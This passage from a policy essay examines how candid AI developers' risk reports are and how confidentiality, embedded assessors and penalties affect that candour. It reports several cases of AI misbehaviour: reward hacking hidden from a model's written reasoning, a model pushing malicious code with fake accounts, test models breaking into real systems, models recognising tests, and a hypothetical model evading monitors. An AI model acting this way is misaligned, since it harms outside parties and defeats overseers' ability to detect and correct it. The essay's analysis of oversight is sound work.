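Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. This could teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

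That seems to have happened. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while hacking-related features became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google corrected the mistake, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the earlier drop.

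These figures are worse together than separately. Suppose the model initially took 100 shortcuts, 11 of them silently, and that the total rose by 26%, in line with the features of its solutions. It would then take 126 shortcuts, about 46 of them silently, which is roughly four times as many silent shortcuts as before. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

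Of the signs of candor set out earlier, the disclosure shows detail most clearly. No competitor could reuse those numbers, and Google included the one that makes the error look worst. The disclosure is milder as an admission, because the run was small and not part of any production model, which gave regulators little reason to act against a product. It also supports Google's own policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. An outsider would need Google's training records to check the figures.

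Even so, Google could have left the episode out without anyone noticing, and it chose to publish it for competitors and critics to read. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that companies are frank only in private. (The experiment is also an odd miniature of the reporting problem, since the model became less open about its conduct after Google penalized it for writing about it, though a company has motives that a small training run does not.)

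### Anthropic's accounts of its models' conduct

Anthropic's admissions are more damaging because they concern harm to outsiders. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

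AISI (2026) found that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across several developers' models and found such actions in ten of them. If those 122 runs included the 43 Mythos 5 runs, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and all the other models together misbehaved in one of 79.

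Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Few companies describe their main product in such terms, and the assessment also matches the main facts found by AISI, an outside examiner. But this agreement is weaker evidence of candor because AISI had already published its own report on August 4. When Anthropic published in October, it could still choose how to describe the incident, but it could no longer keep it from the public.

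Outside findings are most useful where they differ from the developer's own account. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic about why newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. Anthropic's training may have improved, or the newer models may have been better at recognizing a test. The first explanation reflects much better on the company. Readers know the question is open because a second organization examined the evidence and published its view.

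Another set of incidents is better evidence of what Anthropic discloses voluntarily. On July 30 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run.

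Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A crude filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

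Anthropic explained how it had made the mistake in its earlier count, when it could have corrected the number quietly. The count was wrong because Anthropic had not searched widely enough, a problem that neither confidentiality nor publicity would fix directly. Preparing evidence for an outside evaluator did help, even before the evaluator had read any of it. The reliability of the search is also open to question because Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, although it did find the four cases Anthropic already knew about.

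### Vague promises

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI developers against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Area | Median score | Best practice found across the 12 frameworks |
|---|---|---|
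| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows the score a hypothetical developer would get by adopting the strongest commitment any company had made on each criterion. Its overall score would be 54%, three times the median. Most developers could therefore promise much more than they do by adopting commitments other companies have already made, though a commitment that suits one company may not suit another.

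The frameworks' wording resembles that of insurers' reports. Most developers write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and don't make clear who makes the final decision. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" that aren't tied to a measurement. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal audit. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

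A developer can score low and still be candid. A framework consists mainly of promises about the future, and a developer can be vague about how it would respond to a danger because it doesn't know. The study measured whether the documents contained commitments, not how good those commitments were or whether the company kept them. A developer with good lawyers and a long document might therefore outscore one with careful staff and a thin document.

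Publication may nonetheless make frameworks vaguer. In California, a developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. An official can tell whether a company kept a promise to pause development when a model passes a particular test, but hardly anyone can tell whether it kept a promise to consider pausing as appropriate. Like the tax form that gave companies a reason to reduce their reserves, the rule lets a company lower its legal exposure by changing a document without changing its conduct. The law can't explain all the vagueness, however, because the first developers published frameworks in 2023, two years before California passed it.

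The same vagueness would probably be less useful to a company in a confidential document, because the AI Office can keep asking what "as appropriate" means. But that difference comes from the AI Office's power to demand an answer, not from confidentiality. A company can ignore the same question from an ordinary reader of its public framework.

### Evidence that developers don't produce

A report can be detailed and still lack the most important number. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examined Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it took the situation for a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32%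 to 36% for three earlier models.

Anthropic published an awkward figure that outsiders could not have measured. But cheema objects that it gave little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior, so readers can't tell how much to discount the reassuring results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1% of all tests, and never in the 43% that it recognizes as tests. It then misbehaves in about 1.75% of the tests it doesn't recognize (1 ÷ 0.57), which might be a tolerable correction. But if it mostly recognizes the tests most likely to make it misbehave, its rate of misbehavior outside tests could be many times higher than 1%.

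The motor insurer made a similar omission when it reported its solvency ratio but not how a storm would change it. Anthropic may have made the estimate and left it out, or may not have made one. The effect is also hard to measure, because researchers need a way to make the model believe that a test is real.

Ezell and Bucknall (2025), in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, provide a way to sort such cases. They argue that developers control much of the evidence about their own risks and may have reasons to prevent, hide or distort it. Drawing on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, they distinguish four practices:

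- influencing what research people do, and how;
- controlling who sees the results, inside and outside the company;
- shaping how far others trust the evidence;
- avoiding or limiting any acknowledgment of the risk.

Confidentiality mostly affects the second practice and perhaps the fourth. It can't reveal the result of a test the developer never ran. Leitner and Yilmaz's bank ran only the crude test because the regulator would see the precise one, and an AI developer could reason the same way about testing whether its model helps people make weapons. The developer could also run the test badly, such as by giving the model too little time or the wrong tools, and then truthfully report that the model had failed.

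Ezell and Bucknall argue from incentives and from other industries' records, so their argument is better evidence of what AI developers could do than of what they have done. The remedies they list include limits on confidentiality, which would make existing evidence harder to hide. But they also list an expansion of legal privileges, which would let companies keep some documents from litigants and could make them less afraid to create such evidence.

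### One report in two versions

The closest thing to a direct comparison of confidential and public versions of a risk report comes from METR. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, meaning the chance that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the unredacted draft and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the difference.

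METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as relatively small. Anthropic had removed technical details of how it filters training data and trains models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and how its internal research was going. It marked each redaction where it occurred, which assured readers that the rest was intact. Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercial information. METR agreed that the removed passages fit those reasons and that the redactions were justified on balance.

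Only two of the redacted passages mattered to METR's assessment of the argument. One estimated how much more computing Anthropic had effectively used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and the other described how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Both supported Anthropic's case by helping to rule out a large, unnoticed jump in ability. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared. METR did not report that the full version contained worse news about the models than the public one.

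METR learned more by asking questions. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered, in confidence, that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information about the problem in a report on another model.

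Anthropic's first answer was wrong even though it was confidential and METR had no power to punish the company. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was lying, since it rechecked and corrected the answer when METR followed up. But METR's conclusion depended partly on that answer, because a model that has learned to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning is harder to catch. METR also tried to compare the checklist with what employees believed, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies.

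METR's criticism also changed the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, though some of the 12 were new. METR still agreed that the risk was low.

Later reviews show what METR thought of Anthropic's reports when it could read more than the public:

| Anthropic's report | What METR read | METR's judgment |
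|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unredacted report and other materials | Evidence generally clear, reasoning weak in several places; risk very low but not negligible |
| Automation of AI research, February 2026 | Report with five passages missing from the public version | Report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Automation of AI research, August 2026 | Private version and extensive nonpublic data | Risk low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

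In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's own assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. It also admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without the weeks of public use that had already passed without a major incident, a check on the report that no confidential document could supply.

The February report on automated research relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, broad questions and framing, and because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds up their work. METR had the report's five redacted passages when it reached this view, so they did not make the argument convincing. For an updated review, Anthropic also gave METR an internal critique of the report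 and some results from monitoring the pace of its research.

By August, Anthropic and METR disagreed about a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since its previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A company can be open about its data and still interpret them in the way that suits it, as banks did when they interpreted standards for risk data narrowly.

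Readers also have to trust that METR was free to say what it thought. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October 2026 review of another part of the August report, discloses that Anthropic could have redacted it or vetoed its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the review of automated research, Anthropic could redact only nonpublic information, and METR could reveal whether anything had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also accepted redactions in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, which left out some details of a similar checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, a METR staff member, says these omissions did not affect the conclusions.

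These comparisons are limited evidence about confidential filings. Anthropic wrote its full reports knowing that it would publish most of the text, so anything it was unwilling to tell the public may be missing from both versions. It also chose METR as a reader, and METR cannot fine it or withdraw its models. By contrast, developers write the summaries they send to California for officials alone and cannot choose who reads them.

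## What would make AI developers' risk reports franker?

Researchers who want AI developers to report more about their risks often borrow the bank regulators' argument that firms are more open when the public cannot read what they disclose. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to developers whose internal controls are too weak to describe comfortably in public. They suggest that if outside reviewers agree to keep their findings confidential, developers will mind the scrutiny less and the reviews will be more open.

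They cite *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), which proposes that outside firms check whether developers keep their published safety promises. Homewood and colleagues are more tentative, writing only that confidentiality "may" make employees and managers less averse to reviewers, and they offer no data or source for this. A page later they warn that companies might censor themselves if detailed results go to bodies close to a regulator, which is the main objection to the argument.

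Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues concede part of that objection. They write that keeping a report private limits the damage to a developer's public reputation, but that regulators may still find its practices inadequate. They also accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. They consider the temptation weak because a written report can be used against a developer that turns out to have misled its readers, but this deters only developers that expect someone to find out.

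The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a similar argument. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* warns that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or helping a competitor. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum reports that this led to concrete safety improvements in the first year, but gives no figures. The arrangement is closer to Danish air traffic controllers' immunity than to an insurer's confidential filing, because a rival company, unlike a regulator, can't fine a developer or withdraw its model.

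The most direct evidence for the argument comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which had a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

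The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. On this point Anthropic was franker in private. But this is only one figure, which Anthropic may have been guarding from competitors. The private reader was also an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen and that could not punish it, so the example is little evidence of what a developer would tell a regulator.

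### Different details for different readers

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more elaborate form of confidentiality. Governments would receive the most information, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, incidents and safeguards. For example, only governments would learn where a developer's data centers are, but all three groups would learn that a model had found new flaws in software. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any.

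Reports to other developers and experts could also omit the company's name, while officials would still see it. This would protect reputations only if readers couldn't guess the name, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests described in a report might reveal it. That seems likely because there are so few frontier developers.

These measures reduce the harm a developer might suffer from rivals and the public when it admits a risk, but they don't limit what officials might do with the admission. To address this, Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from legal liability arising from what they report, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. They also recognize that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, much as Leitner and Yilmaz's bank avoided the precise test. Their proposal draws on practice in aviation, finance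 and healthcare, but they have not tested whether it makes anyone more candid.

### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has nearly the same access to a developer's staff and systems as an employee. Embedding assessors mainly raises the chance that someone discovers what a report leaves out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring also found gaps.

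An assessor on site can compare a developer's written claims with how its systems behave and what its staff say. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not raised with senior managers. But employees may keep quiet to protect their pay or avoid retaliation, or move sensitive conversations to channels the assessor can't see.

How much pressure an assessor puts on a developer depends on what the assessor may publish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues distinguish four possibilities:

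- nothing, so that only the developer and perhaps some officials learn of the review;
- a statement that the review took place;
- a summary of the findings, the access the assessor had and the main uncertainties;
- a detailed report with the evidence and reasoning.

Announcing only that a review took place could mislead the public, who may take a company's willingness to be reviewed as proof that it passed. A summary reveals the conclusion but gives outsiders little means of checking it. Either a summary or a detailed report could come with an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause might persuade more developers to take part, but it removes the threat of exposure when the findings are bad.

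Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. The assessor would state whether the omissions affected the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed similar limits, allowing redactions only for security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and other parties' confidential information.

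The terms that developers have agreed to vary:

| Arrangement | Access | What the developer can remove or delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days on site, for one incident | Any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the work |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Ongoing, similar to an employee's | Certain sensitive findings |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request delays |

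Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees work in its offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says it can require some redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) lists its four assessors as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all publish independently.

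A developer's right to redact a report can matter as much as a right to veto it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep its rivals from using confidential information to speed up their own work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

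Readers therefore got METR's verdict without most of the grounds for it. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The difference may be due to the subject matter. A developer can reveal a monitoring weakness it has fixed without helping its rivals much, but evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its research is close to a trade secret.

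### Who chooses the assessor

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties could legally audit the company.

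The criticism about closeness is partly valid, but METR's ties did not stop it from publicly judging one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate. The criticism about authority is harder to answer, because an assessor that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason to be lenient even if it takes no money. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to please the plants that hired them, and the reform worked partly because the plants could no longer choose their auditors.

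Nothing like random assignment or a central fund exists for AI yet. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, so developers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest milder protections, such as rotating assessors, disclosing conflicts of interest, banning payment that depends on the findings, and making assessors wait before they join the developer. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

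Voluntary assessment also puts the developers that agree to it at a disadvantage. They risk bad publicity, and lawyers may later obtain the assessors' notes, while rivals that refuse avoid both risks. The companies with the most to hide can decline, like the Gujarat plants that submitted no audit.

### Asking for evidence of risk

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that developers should compile the important evidence for and against serious risk, instead of writing a safety case, in which a developer argues that its model is safe enough to use. The report would cover incidents, broken commitments, employees' own views of the danger, and risks that the company has too little evidence to rule out, but it would not have to state how large the risk is.

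Greenblatt prefers reports on the evidence mainly because he thinks researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so, particularly if the company is going to release it anyway. Researchers reporting on the evidence have less of a conclusion to defend, though he admits that they would still be under pressure to play down their concerns. He also thinks that checking whether developers follow their own policies achieves little, because the policies are so weak and vague.

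Greenblatt takes seriously the objection that this gives up too much. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so missing evidence counts against it. With a risk report, a developer that avoids looking for danger can truthfully say it found no compelling evidence of any. He replies that in practice developers would write bad safety cases, and that these would not alarm the public enough to stop the developers. He would still have developers announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that their models are safe, and perhaps include a safety case in the report for others to criticize.

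This reply is plausible, but it doesn't remove the developer's incentive not to look for risks. To counter that incentive, a risk report would need a list of tests, and the developer would have to run each one or explain why it didn't. Calling a document a risk report also doesn't guarantee that the developer will write it candidly. METR found that the evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its reassuring conclusion.

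Greenblatt proposes more specific rules, under which the company would publish a policy in advance that limits redactions to important intellectual property with little bearing on risk and perhaps very dangerous information. Named outside experts with no conflicts of interest would check the company's cuts against that policy and comment on whether the redactions removed key evidence. A published policy makes it harder for a company to cut an embarrassing passage and call it a trade secret. It would have helped less with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, where much of the evidence about risk was also commercially valuable.

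Ideally, he would have an embedded outside team write the report itself, as the auditors did in Gujarat. But he warns that managers who expect the team to publish bad news may share less of it with their own staff. Both the company and the team would then understand the company's risks less well.

### Informants and false statements

Employees can tell the authorities what a company has left out of its risk report, and the law can make it safer for them to do so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, on the principle of "trust but verify". SB 53, which California passed later that year, forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees may report to the state's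 attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and keep the employee informed about the investigation.

These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They are the most likely to have seen a bad test result, but an engineer elsewhere in the company who hears about it would have to rely on more general laws. The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's whistleblower directive to violations of the act. The directive protects a wider range of people, including contractors and job applicants, if they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported was true.

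When several people know about a problem, even a small chance that each will report it can add up. Suppose ten employees have seen a result that the company left out of its report, and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one tells them is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one reports it rises to 65%. Real colleagues influence each other, so the true chance could be lower.

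Penalties for false statements give developers more to lose if they are caught. California bans false statements about catastrophic risk and also forbids large developers to mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and honest, reasonable mistakes are exempt. The EU's rule is stricter, because the European Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer to a formal request, even if nothing in the answer is false and the omission was only negligent. But the rule applies only when officials make a request, so they need some idea of what to ask.

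The EU and California rules differ more in the size of their fines than in their wording. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of yearly revenue, or $600 million for a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If a lie had a 1% chance of being discovered, the expected fine would be at most $6 million in the EU and $10,000 in California. Neither rule clearly covers a developer that never ran the relevant test, although calling a model safe without testing it might count as misleading.

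### What finance has that AI lacks

The evidence that checking improves reports comes mostly from industries where inspectors know what to measure. An examiner can recalculate a solvency ratio, for example. AI developers have no such agreed number, and the thresholds in their frameworks are often too vague for anyone to prove that a model has crossed them. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning vague promises into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent, such as whether the company has named two people to keep its safety case accurate after a model's release. A reviewer could check that in minutes, but a company can name two people who then do nothing, so the controls may become another form of box-ticking.

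Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose some disclosures that are harder to satisfy with a token effort. In one, a developer reports what share of the changes to the system that trains its best models are reviewed by a human expert. An assessor could draw 200 changes at random from the records and count how many were reviewed. That would test this part of the report well, though the count would include reviews by someone who approves every change.

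AI also has few past losses to check a forecast against. Economists caught banks understating their trading risk because a bank has about 250 trading days a year, and each one tests its estimate. If an AI developer reports a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe when its staff privately believe 3%, five years without a catastrophe would be 95% likely at 1% and 86% likely at 3%, so those years would hardly help a supervisor tell whether the developer had understated the risk.

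Less serious events could provide more data. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A developer could forecast how often its agents will try to get around their restrictions in the next quarter, and an assessor could compare the forecast with the logs. An accurate forecast of small failures would not prove that the company was right about large ones, just as an insurer's cautious forecasts for ordinary years are weak evidence that it has judged the risk of a ruinous storm correctly.

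The shortage of expert supervisors may ease faster, because more funding can help. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and examiners permanently on site at the largest banks. Kolt and colleagues say that for AI, governments have to develop a new "muscle" that combines security, technical skill, authority and independence. Private reviewers have gaps too. Homewood and colleagues rate the big accounting firms high on audit experience and low on knowledge of AI, and evaluators such as METR the opposite, so they suggest combining the two.

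Developers may also know less about their own risks than insurers usually know about theirs. During three weeks at Anthropic, METR found weaknesses that the company had not known about and so could not have reported, even with a promise of confidentiality. Inspection is therefore more valuable in AI than the comparison with finance suggests, because an assessor can find problems the developer doesn't know about as well as those it left out of its report.

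An AI developer's risk report is easier to check than an insurer's estimate in one respect. Nobody can repeat a hurricane to check the insurer's estimate, but an assessor with access to the model can repeat the developer's test on an identical copy, much as the colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. This check is weaker if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

### One bad result under three regimes

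In a hypothetical example, a developer tests whether its new model can carry out forbidden actions without being detected by its monitoring system. The previous model succeeded in 2% of attempts, and the new one succeeds in 12%. The developer can include this result in its risk report or write only that it tests its monitoring regularly.

Under the first regime, the developer files a confidential report with officials who do not inspect. If it admits the result, the officials' likely response costs it $10 million. If it hides the result, the chance of discovery is 5%, and discovery costs it only $100 million because the officials keep what they learn to themselves.

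In the second case, the developer publishes the report and nobody inspects. An admission now also costs $50 million in lost customers and bad press. Public readers raise the chance of discovery only to 10%, because they cannot see the test records. But discovery is now public and costs the developer $200 million.

Under the third, the developer files the report confidentially, and an embedded assessor can examine the records and publish its conclusion, but not the figures. The assessor has a 60% chance of finding a hidden result. If the developer admits the result, the assessor writes that monitoring has weakened, which costs the developer $20 million in addition to the cost of the officials' response.

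| | Confidential filing alone | Publication alone | Confidential filing with an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of admitting the result | $10 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Chance of discovery if hidden | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Loss if discovered | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected cost of hiding it | $5 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| What the developer does | Hides it | Hides it | Admits it |
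| Chance of discovery needed for an admission | 10% | 30% | 15% |

The last row shows that the developer would admit the result in a confidential filing if the chance of discovery were just above 10%, but in a public report only if it exceeded 30%. Without inspection, the actual chance is too low in both cases. With an assessor, an admission harms the developer more than it would under confidential filing alone, but the developer still makes one because hiding the result has become so risky.

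An exit clause that let the developer block the assessor's conclusion would undo this, because the public would learn only that a review had taken place. Suppose the resulting suspicion cost the developer $10 million. Hiding the result would then have an expected cost of $6 million, compared with $10 million for admitting it to officials, so the developer would hide it.

A severe enough official response would also lead the developer to hide the result, even with an assessor. Suppose the response costs the developer the same amount whether it admits the result or the assessor exposes it. The developer then admits the result if the response costs less than $235 million. At $235 million, admitting and hiding both have an expected cost of $255 million, and above that the developer would rather hide the result and take the 40% chance that the assessor misses it. In a confidential filing with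 no assessor, it would hide the result if the response cost more than about $5 million.

The developer could also have avoided the problem by not running the test. Suppose it expects, before testing, a one-in-three chance of a bad result, which would cost it $30 million under the third regime. The test's expected cost is then $10 million. If the developer values the answer at only $4 million, it will skip the test unless skipping costs it more than $6 million. An assessor free to publish that the developer didn't run the test could impose that cost, and an assessor with access to the model could run the test itself.
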